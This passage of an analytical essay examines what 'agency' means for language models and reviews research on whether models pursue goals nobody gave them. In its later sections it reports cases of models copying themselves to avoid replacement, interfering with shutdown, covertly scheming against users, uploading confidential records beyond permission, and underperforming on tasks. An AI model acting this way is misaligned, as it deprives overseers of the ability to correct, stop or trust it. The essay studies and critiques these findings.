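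They wrote before ChatGPT came out and don't apply the test to language models, but it isn't difficult to do so.

| System | What changes | Does it adapt as it stands? | Does it adapt if its creation counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No | Yes, its designers would have wired it differently |
| Base model, producing one token | Readers see "no" whenever the model produces "yes" | No | Not through training, which ignores what readers see |
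| Model trained by reward, producing one token | The same | No | Yes, if the reward depended on what readers saw |
| Email agent | The "archive" tool now deletes messages | Usually, once it has read about the change | Yes |

The difference between the base model and the model trained by reward supports janus's argument about simulators. Even if base training counts as part of the system, the system doesn't adapt to its effects on readers, but it can once developers reward the model for those effects.

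The email agent can adapt even though its parameters stay fixed. If the tool's new description says that "archive" deletes messages, a competent model will stop using it to file them. If nobody updates the description, the model may go on deleting messages until a result in its prompt shows that they are gone. Kenton and colleagues are confident that humans count as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different consequences. The same is true of a language model. Miehling and colleagues, who base their own definition on this one, also say that language models adapt through context without changing their parameters, and that thermostats don't adapt at all. They add that this is autonomy over means, since the definition takes the goal as given.

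The change in behaviour has to serve the system's goal, though. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may also adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. If the email agent stops archiving messages because someone added a blank line to its instructions, that isn't a sign of agency. Ward thinks a system should adapt in ways that serve its goal reliably across many kinds of environment.

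Counting the creation process also has the awkward consequence that a rock and the plumber who chose it to fit a pipe together pass the test, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. A hammer and its manufacturer would pass too. It seems more natural to say that the person is the agent and the object is their tool. The same could be said of the thermostat and its designers, which would fit Margaryan's view. Reward training is harder to describe this way, because a largely automatic process finds the policy and the engineers may not know what it has found, though people still chose the reward.

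### How much better than chance

Under Kenton's definition, a system either is an agent or isn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It builds on Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal to a system insofar as doing so helps us predict its behaviour. It measures how much better we predict that behaviour by assuming the goal than by guessing at random.

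To apply this, we need to know what a system with a given goal would do, allowing for mistakes. If U(d) is how good option d is for the goal, they predict each option with probability

π(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The number β says how reliably the system picks good options. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best one. The observer uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best. With n options to choose from, the score is

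average of [log π(choice) − log(1/n)]

Suppose the email agent often has to choose between two meeting times, and only one of them suits everybody. Give the better time a value of +1 and the worse one −1, and suppose the agent picks the better time 90% of the time. The best prediction is then also 90%, which requires exp(2β) = 0.9/0.1 = 9, or β ≈ 1.1. The score is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37

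These are natural logarithms, so the score is in nats (0.69 nats make one bit). An agent that always picked the better time would score log 1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. An agent that was right 80% of the time would score only 0.19, so the score falls quickly as mistakes become more common.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting randomly. If the agent gets nine choices right out of ten, that sequence is about 40 times as probable under the 90% prediction as under coin-tossing. The maximum score grows with the number of options, because always choosing correctly is then less likely to happen by luck. Always finding the one suitable time among a hundred scores 4.6. The score doesn't change if someone doubles all the values, and it is zero for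 anything the system can't affect.

An agent that always picked the worse time would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no accident either, and they mention that one could give its score a minus sign. A working thermostat always takes the better of its two options, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 per decision. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling machine, the thermostat always takes the worse option and still scores 0.69, or −0.69 with the minus sign. All three groups build on Dennett's idea, but Kenton and colleagues say that the same thermostat isn't an agent, and Orseau and colleagues say that it is a borderline case.

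The measure is also hard to apply to a language model. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing those outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own text isn't very informative. The observer has to choose something outside the text, such as whether the meeting takes place, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong thing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have nonetheless begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, in one case separating it from skill at the task.

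### Does agency depend on the frame?

The three tests disagree partly because each requires choices that the system doesn't determine. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think this is unavoidable. They divide the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which the enactive argument also uses, into four conditions. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate choice to judge each condition, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

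They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. The email agent's memory files could likewise count as part of the agent or part of its world. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own test. Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A system that always gives the same response to the same input may look like a fixed rule or like something that adapts to each new situation.

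McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result about goals in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. If a system behaves deterministically, there is always some combination of a goal and an environment for which its behaviour is the single best policy, and usually there are many. Finding a goal that fits the behaviour perfectly therefore shows very little. An observer needs a further reason to prefer certain goals, for example that they are simpler or also predict what the system does in new situations.

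Abel and colleagues show convincingly that the tests depend on such choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. A cell makes its own membrane, so Barandiaran would say that it sets its own boundary without an observer. Abel and colleagues consider only systems with inputs and outputs, and they are probably right that nothing similar fixes the boundary of those. Even for these systems, though, some choices serve a purpose better than others. Someone deciding whether to leave the email agent running tonight needs to know how it will behave with its present parameters, because nobody will retrain it before morning. A regulator who wants to know why a company's models keep flattering their users needs to consider the training as well.

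Abel and colleagues take the word "frame" from physics, where a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Physicists can convert one speed exactly into the other, but Abel and colleagues don't yet have a rule for converting between their frames. They say they also still need a precise definition of a frame, a formal proof of their claim and a good way of choosing between frames. They suggest one option from Dennett, which is to choose the frame that predicts or explains best.

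### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their technical objections, they replace MacDermott's cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it turns, so optimal and random behaviour look the same. The measure gives a score of zero here. But that seems right, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a choice that makes no difference gives no evidence of what the mouse wants.

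Their objection about the precision of goals is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. One of MacDermott's own experiments has the same problem. In a simulated grid, widening the target from one square to four cut the measured goal-directedness of the best policy from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easy goal gives less evidence. But when MacDermott and colleagues had a computer search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed at about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one they had set.

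This matters for safety because an email agent whose goal is to solve its owner's problems may behave for months exactly like one whose goal is to make its owner believe they are solved. We could try to tell them apart by changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do. For example, we could give the agent a chance to hide a mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites theoretical work showing that such experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent pursues its goal perfectly in every new environment, which no real system does.

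Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect looking inside the network to help much either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is rather weak evidence about large language models, whose internal activity can be more revealing than their raw parameters. Andreas, for example, could tell from his model's internal state what kind of author it was imitating, although imitating an author with certain beliefs isn't the same as having a goal.

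With more than one agent, the calculations soon become unmanageable. If two mice want the same cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them, but they would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch what happens. That is sensible, though researchers still have to describe what they saw, and a description like "it kept trying to get the password" attributes a goal to the system.

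### Dennett's answer

Dennett rejected the conclusion that nothing is really an agent if agency depends on the observer's choices. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his view, whether a system "is" an agent has no observer-independent answer, but how well the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour for a given observer is an objective fact. For example, an observer can choose to treat the weather as an agent with moods, but doing so won't improve their forecasts.

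In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity isn't one of a chair's parts, but we can use it to work out whether the chair will tip over, because it reflects real forces. We could also define the average position of everyone called Kevin, but we could learn almost nothing else from it. Dennett thinks that centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they are good abstractions, and that beliefs are real in much the same way.

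He also imagined Martians who could predict human beings from physics alone. They could calculate every movement of someone's fingers and throat as that person bought shares, but if they saw only the movements, they would miss a pattern. The buyer could have ordered by phone, by letter or through a friend, with the same effect on the market. The physical movements would have had little in common, and only a description in terms of what the buyer wanted captures what they shared.

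The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues similarly in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we should talk about beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple rule already covers everything it does. The email agent fits the condition much better. When it looks up an address, rewrites a message and waits until morning to send it, the three steps make little sense together until we know that it is trying to reach a particular colleague. That goal explains the behaviour even though a person supplied it.

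Dennett held that our own beliefs and desires are also patterns that others find by treating us as rational, and that there is no further fact about whether we really have them. Many people who accept this about a chess program find it hard to believe about themselves. If they are right that human agency involves something more, then a language model could pass all three formal tests and still lack it.

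## Which disagreements are about words and which are about facts

An admirer of Dennett and an enactive philosopher could watch the email agent for a month, agree about everything it did, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Neither would clearly be wrong about the software. Harari and Margaryan may disagree in much the same way, although they also seem to disagree about what is happening in the world.

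### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell disagreements about words from disagreements about facts. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who disagree about the answer still agree on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so separating the two meanings settles their dispute.

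People often can't define their words as neatly as James did, so Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word instead. The two sides then use their remaining words to look for a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute wasn't only about language. For example, two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop that word and still disagree about whether he held the knife. Astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet will probably find much less to say once they drop the word.

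Sometimes people ban a disputed word and then have the same dispute over another word, so they ban that one too. In debates about AI, people who give up "agent" can carry on the same argument with "autonomous" or "decides by itself".

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces X with numbered terms, one for each side's definition. Here, *agent₁* can mean something that selects among options to serve some end, when nobody fixed the selection beforehand, and *agent₂* can mean something that has Bandura's four features and the feelings that go with them. Harari could say that the email agent is an agent₁ but not an agent₂, since he sees no evidence that AIs feel anything. Margaryan could probably say the same, because Ober and Tasioulas, whom she cites, accept that AI systems run without human guidance and surprise their designers. Much of the disagreement over "AI is an agent"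 is therefore about what the word "agent" means.

The disagreement over whether AI is a "tool" is also partly about the word. In the Morning Calm interview, Harari described every earlier invention as "merely a tool, entirely subject to our control", so when he denies that AI is a tool, he is partly denying that people fully control it. Margaryan says that AI is a tool which *should* stay under human control. Both want people in charge, and the factual question that remains is how much control people have now.

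### Five systems, five views

The table applies the views from the last four sections to five systems. The email agent is the model running in a loop with a standing instruction. Nobody has published judgments on all five systems, so several cells are inferences about cases that a view's supporters haven't discussed.

| System | Decides by itself (Harari) | Persons only | Self-maintaining things only | Predictor until made an agent | Pattern in behaviour |
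|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Doesn't apply | Borderline |
| Chess program that taught itself | Yes | No | No | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| Base model | Probably not | No | No | No, but it can write characters with goals | Weakly |
| Chat assistant | Yes, on a loose reading | No | No | Perhaps the character, but not the network | Yes |
| Email agent | Yes | No | No, though it comes closest | Yes, because people made it one | Yes |

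The thermostat is borderline in the last column because Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards it. In his example, as *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports it, the thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees and wants it to be at 65. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" and not an agent, because it uses its target only for comparison with the current temperature. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that if any preferred state is enough for agency, the concept no longer distinguishes much, since flames and hurricanes also keep themselves stable for a while. The dispute about thermostats is entirely verbal, because these writers all expect the thermostat to behave the same way. The objection in *A Matter of Time* is best understood as advice about which definition is more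 useful.

The chess program gets a "no" on the self-maintenance view, but it partly meets that view's requirements. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from where its standards come from. A program that learns by playing against itself does evaluate its play, because it learns from its own wins and losses. A base model doesn't, since training scores its predictions from outside. But the chess program didn't choose what counts as winning, and nothing happens to it if it loses.

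Harari's column depends on how strictly one reads his three criteria (learning, deciding and inventing). In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a machine that can't do these things by itself is "not really an AI". A strict reading excludes a base model and even a chat assistant without a memory. He clearly doesn't want to exclude ChatGPT, so he probably means something looser.

On the predictor view, whether a chat assistant is an agent depends on whether "it" refers to the network or to the character the network plays. Banning the word "agent" doesn't remove this ambiguity. Whether the network has preferences of its own, separate from the character's, is a question of fact that researchers are still investigating.

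Two columns contain only "no", which makes their supporters look more united than they are. Chalmers points out that people can also agree only verbally, accepting the same sentence but meaning different things by it. Margaryan denies that the email agent is an agent, and so do Barandiaran and Almendros. If it had to cover its own running costs or shut down, Barandiaran and Almendros would have some reason to reconsider, but Margaryan would not.

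### How far the words vary

People who build and study these systems don't agree on the terms either. In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (January 2026), Milosevic and Rabhi write that "LLM agents" (agents built on large language models) "lack agency" because they carry out assigned tasks without forming goals. They reserve "genuine agency" for "agentic AI", which works out which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them.

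The paper's own example makes the distinction hard to apply. It classes ReAct, a common agent loop in which the model reasons before each action, as agentic AI. It credits ReAct with true agency because ReAct chooses its actions and adjusts them to the results. That is autonomy over means, but the paper's definition requires autonomy over goals. The email agent works much like ReAct, so it is agentic AI by the example but only an LLM agent by the definition.

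Milosevic and Rabhi adapted their scheme from Sapkota and colleagues, who use "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents work together. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) gives this as the popular meaning and warns software engineers that philosophers mean something else by agency. In the popular sense, a single email agent isn't agentic AI, however independent it is, but two agents that share a job might be, even if they follow instructions closely. Researchers increasingly write "agentic" instead of "agent" because "agent" is ambiguous, according to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), but "agentic" is clearly ambiguous too.

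"Autonomy" also has more than one meaning. Milosevic and Rabhi treat it as only one part of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" "almost interchangeably", because autonomy is the only part of agency that its experiments vary. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), trace the confusion back to the 1990s. Russell and Norvig considered a system autonomous if it could direct its actions towards a goal, and it didn't much matter who had chosen the goal. The roboticist Tim Smithers required an autonomous system's behaviour to come from the system itself and keep evolving, so that an observer couldn't predict it.

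Lawyers use "agent" in yet another sense. A legal agent, such as an estate agent, is supposed to act on someone else's behalf, whereas Franklin and Graesser's software agent pursues "its own agenda". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a British judge who complained in 1897 that no word is more "constantly abused" than "agent".

These differences can make people sound further apart than they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) counts AI systems as agents without requiring mental states like ours. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) suggests that AI agents lack genuine agency, because nobody has shown that they have such states. But it still opposes developing fully autonomous agents, so someone can deny that AI has agency without thinking it is safe.

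One option is to invent a term that leaves the dispute open. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls language models "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Saying that the email agent quasi-believes the meeting is on Thursday means that we can interpret its behaviour that way. It may or may not have real beliefs. The prefix is useful as long as readers don't take "quasi" to mean "fake", which would restart the dispute.

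### What is left without the word

If we ban "agent", "agency", "autonomy" and "tool", at least three questions remain:

- Do models pursue goals that nobody gave them?
- How much do deployed systems decide without a person?
- Who should answer for the results?

The question about goals is factual, but the word "gave" is ambiguous. Nobody told the model trained on insecure code to become hostile, but its training still caused the hostility. Two people who agree on this could still disagree about whether people gave the model this trait, if one means "caused" and the other means "intended". To avoid this second verbal dispute, we can ask separately whether anyone instructed the model to pursue an outcome, whether anyone intended it to, and whether it keeps pursuing that outcome when circumstances change. Unintended goals are the most worrying kind because developers are unlikely to have prepared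 for them.

The question about deployed systems is also factual, though the word "decide" can cause confusion here too. We could ask instead what share of a system's actions take effect before anyone has looked at them, and how much harm those actions could do. A thermostat acts unsupervised all night, but it can't do much damage. Software that proposes bombing targets may need approval for every one, and then it matters a great deal whether the reviewer spends twenty seconds or an hour on each. We could answer much of this from records of what systems did and who approved it, without a theory of agency.

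Whether a system has goals of its own doesn't determine how much it can do without permission. A system with no goals of its own might run most of a bank, and a system with a goal nobody intended might be unable to do anything without permission.

Who should answer for the results is partly a factual question, because it depends on who chose the settings and who could have foreseen the harm, and partly a moral one. Suppose the email agent sends a client's confidential file to the wrong person. Two people could know every setting, message and relevant law, and still disagree about whether the owner or the company that sold the software ought to pay. Chalmers's test has an exception for such cases. If we ban "ought", then "right" and "should", we may be unable to state the disagreement, but only because we have no moral words left. He calls these *bedrock* disputes and thinks they can be real.

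A verdict from the table wouldn't settle who is to blame either. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that only something that owns its commitments and acts for reasons can be morally responsible, and that picking tokens at random isn't choosing. If Keshet is right, we shouldn't blame the model, but we still have to divide the blame among its owner, vendor and developer.

Fourie (2026) points out in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the law can also separate things that morality usually keeps together. A newborn has legal rights but can't sign a contract. A company can sign one in its own name, though philosophers still disagree about whether it can be morally responsible for anything. A legislature could in principle treat an AI system as a legal agent without deciding whether it is a moral one.

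The disagreement about whether language models are conscious would also remain after the ban. Chalmers thinks consciousness may be another bedrock concept, so people could agree about everything a system does and still really disagree about whether it has experiences. But this isn't what Harari and most of his critics disagree about.

### Why the word may be worth fighting over

Chalmers doesn't always treat the fact that a dispute is verbal as a reason to stop having it, though Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal sounds like such a reason. Whether a killing counts as "murder" may in some sense be a verbal question, but a great deal depends on the answer. People also react differently to an act once their community calls it torture. What a word *ought* to mean is therefore a substantive question. Chalmers places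 it under "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher C. S. Peirce.

Timaite and Castelle make the best case for treating "agent" as a word of this kind. They argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, not a property inside a system. People ascribe it when they hold someone answerable, for instance by blaming them, asking for their reasons or expecting them to meet an obligation. To show how far AI is from this, they ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. On their view, the email agent could become an agent without any change to its code if customers and courts began to hold it answerable consistently.

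They also think companies have a motive to encourage this. If the public and the law accept that an AI system is an agent, its maker can blame the system when something goes wrong. They call this "agency washing". The danger is real, but calling a system a tool can shift blame too, because people usually hold the user responsible for an accident with a tool such as a hammer. A company that sells an unreliable email agent might prefer that people call it a tool, if that means the customer takes the blame.

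Barandiaran and Almendros would object to leaving the matter to convention. They think we have to work out what language models are by studying how they work, and that the answer matters for ethics and law. They are right that the facts should constrain which word we choose, but we can state those facts without using the word, for example by saying that the email agent does nothing to keep itself in existence. We would need a further, moral argument to conclude from such facts who has obligations to whom.

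Chalmers advises asking what we want to use a concept for. Someone predicting what the email agent will do tonight can use Dennett's definition, while someone deciding whether the agent deserves blame needs something closer to Bandura's. A legislator can write a statutory definition, such as "software that spends money without approval," that needn't match either one.

Harari's slogan and the title of Margaryan's essay also make more sense as recommendations than as descriptions. Harari wants people to be on their guard against AI and thinks the word "agent" will help, while Margaryan wants people to keep control of AI and thinks the word will encourage them to give it up. Who is right depends on how people behave after hearing AI called an agent, and neither her essay nor his interview with Jang includes evidence about that.

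## Do language models pursue goals that nobody gave them?

The Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks that a clever enough machine will try to survive even if nobody tells it to. "Any sufficiently intelligent agent that has the ability to create subgoals" will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, he told Quanta Magazine.

### Survival as a means to an end

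The standard example is a system that someone has told to make paper clips. The system works out that it can't make them once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and a similar reason to collect money and power. It would have the same reasons if it were told to make something more harmless. Researchers call these aims instrumental subgoals. The system has autonomy only over how it pursues the goal it was given, but that includes resisting the people in charge of it.

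Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that for perhaps 30 years people have based arguments about existential risk on the idea that an AI would gather resources and resist being shut off to achieve its goal. She thinks this idea gets intelligence wrong, because a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first accumulate all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks single-minded pursuit of one goal is more typical of a big corporation, a comparison she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. She also notes that nobody expects Sora, a video-generating program, to protect itself from being shut off until it has finished a video. In her view, people suspect chatbots of wanting to survive because chatbots use language so well.

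Mitchell is right that having a goal doesn't turn people into fanatics. But the person fetching coffee still looks before crossing the road, and would probably object if someone locked them in on the way. They don't try to take over the world because they care about many other things and coffee isn't worth much trouble. So a lot depends on how much weight a system gives to finishing its task compared with everything else, including its owner's wish to stop it. If the email agent's goal is to arrange a meeting unless its owner calls it off, it loses nothing by stopping when told. We can't tell from Hinton's argument whether training produces systems like that.

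Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection comes from the enactive view, which holds that a living thing cares about food or danger because it has to keep itself going. On this view, survival can't be a subgoal because it is the source of all an organism's goals. This is a good reply to another of Hinton's remarks, that AIs "want to survive like we do", but a weaker one to the argument about subgoals, since a program that blocks its own shutdown until it has finished a job is a problem whether or not it cares about existing.

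The two accounts predict different behaviour. A system that protects itself only to finish a task should stop doing so when the task is done, or when shutting it down wouldn't affect the result. A system that values its own survival, as an animal does, should keep protecting itself in both cases.

### When the prompt supplies the goal

In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. He said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In the transcripts, the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy and said that nothing else mattered. They had also planted a company email from which the chatbot could learn that its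 replacement wouldn't share this goal and easily find a way to avoid being replaced. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so he may have had another test in mind, though his story is very similar to Apollo's transcripts.

Quanta Magazine concludes that the chatbot cared about being shut down because a human told it to care. That is a fair account of the goal, and the case is not evidence that a model wants to survive for its own sake. But it fits Hinton's argument about subgoals rather well, because people supplied the goal and a strong hint, and the model treated staying in operation as a means.

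*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five language-model agents with and without a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, in the prompt. It used 400 invented scenarios, mostly set in workplaces. Each contained an ordinary short task that the agent was supposed to be able to complete honestly. The researchers could also add pressure, such as a threat of replacement, or hints about what to do. They counted a run as scheming if the agent covertly pursued an aim at odds with what its users wanted.

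An explicit long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five agents and had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. But the agents still schemed in some runs with no goal, pressure or hints, at a rate Ruan and colleagues consider non-trivial. The instructions therefore explain much of the scheming, but not all of it.

We can't conclude from these results that agents scheme this readily in everyday use. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during a trial with a goal and a hint. Human raters who checked 40 of the scenarios gave them an average of only 2.70 out of 4 for whether the agent could solve the task, so doing the task honestly may sometimes have been harder than the researchers intended. The models, which included OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, are also old now.

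In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful choices by 21 models in scenarios where nobody asked for anything harmful. In one example, an AI system called Lyra summarises patient records for a hospital under time pressure, as more patients arrive and staff ask for the next summary. Lyra has a tool that can upload files to an outside service, and the risky response is to send the records there to speed things up. Each scenario also had to include a safe option, so that models weren't forced to make a harmful choice.

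Chen and colleagues found risky choices across the models they tested, and call the cause "intrinsic" misalignment, meaning that it comes from the model's own reasoning. They sort the scenarios by motive, such as seeking power, avoiding oversight or saving effort. But they chose these motives when they wrote the scenarios, and a model that makes the risky choice may not have that motive. The hospital gave Lyra the goal of producing summaries quickly, and uploading confidential records was a terrible means of achieving it.

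The rate of risky choices also depended strongly on the model's persona and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real, as we would expect if the models were playing a role. This is evidence against each model having a fixed aim of its own, because such an aim should persist when the role changes.

Tests of shutdown come closest to supporting Hinton's claim. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete a task. In older questionnaire tests, models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, which developers presumably didn't intend.

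In the new experiment in the same paper, a very small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. According to the paper, choosing KEEP doesn't show that a model has a self-preservation objective or motive. The larger models' interference doesn't show this either, because a goal of finishing the task would explain it equally well. A better test would repeat the shutdown just after the model had finished its task. If the model still interfered, the unfinished task couldn't be the reason.

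### How hard do models try?

The paper-clip argument is most worrying for a system that pursues its goal with everything it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. Task scores alone can't show it, because a model may fail through lack of ability or lack of effort. So they estimated how well each model would do if it used all the relevant abilities it had, and compared that with what it did:

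goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm. If it averages 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random picking out of the 2 cm it was capable of, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

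The experiments used text descriptions of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10% on average, so it had to repeat them to be sure. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In some of these tasks, one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. The researchers first tested the separate skills, such as estimating one block's height, then simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task.

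Most of the eight models fell short of their full ability. Every one took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but it built its tower without doing so, and the tower was worse as a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

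The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, so the score seems to reflect something about the model and not just the puzzle. The score also matched most of the results of a test in which researchers repeatedly knocked down a tower to see whether the model would rebuild it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

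These results concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and such a goal could compete with measuring blocks carefully. Models that seem lazy might therefore be pursuing a goal that their developers, rather than their users, gave them.

So the study provides no direct evidence about autonomy over goals, but it does show that a language model can have a goal without pursuing it at all costs, which supports Mitchell. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions. Training may well have made later models more persistent.

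*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also looks inside the network. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text. In every run where a locked door blocked the way, the model pursued the harmless subgoal of fetching the key, then opened the door and reached the goal.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key 67% of the time. The key's presence reduced the model's chance of reaching the goal from 75.5% to 71.4%.

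Nobody told the model to collect useless keys, and it is hard to believe anyone intended it to. The researchers suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a small but fairly clean example of training conflicting with the goal in the prompt. It would be a stretch to call collecting keys the model's own goal, since the model ignored the key in most runs when fetching it meant a detour. The behavior seems more like a habit that people fall into when they aren't paying attention.

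To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but representing it in the wrong place.

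Probes could also predict the model's next move from its internal activity 66% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 25% by guessing. Before it reasoned, they predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. So the activity contains some information about a plan. It is less clear that the model uses this information. Changing the activity in one layer of the network didn't change what the model did, and the researchers had to change all the layers at once to have an effect. In any case, people had given the model the goal of reaching the square.

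### What agents do with no task

Experiments that give models no task are better evidence about autonomy over goals. When Szeider told six models that they could do what they wanted, each run produced a project, an experiment or some philosophy, whereas most of Kozachek and Srivastava's runs were idle. Comparing the models can help show where these choices came from. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

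Szeider attributes the patterns to training, which seems right, since the models showed different interests when given the same prompt. The consistency is a little less impressive because he ran the models at settings that allow little randomness, though Grok's behavior still varied at the lowest of these settings.

People also influenced the runs more than the phrase "left alone" suggests. One o3 agent promptly set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", which echoes the prompt. A Gemini agent asked the human operator what its purpose was. The operator replied that it was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and told the agent to generate its own goals. These agents had limited autonomy over their goals, because they chose their own topics after people had asked them to.

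None of the 18 agents asked for more abilities, tried to continue after the session ended or complained about existing only in short cycles. If language models had a general urge to survive, these runs would have been a natural place to express it. But each run lasted only ten cycles, and the agents could do little except save notes and write to the operator. Nobody threatened to interrupt a project either, and Hinton's argument predicts trouble when someone tries to stop a system from reaching its goal.

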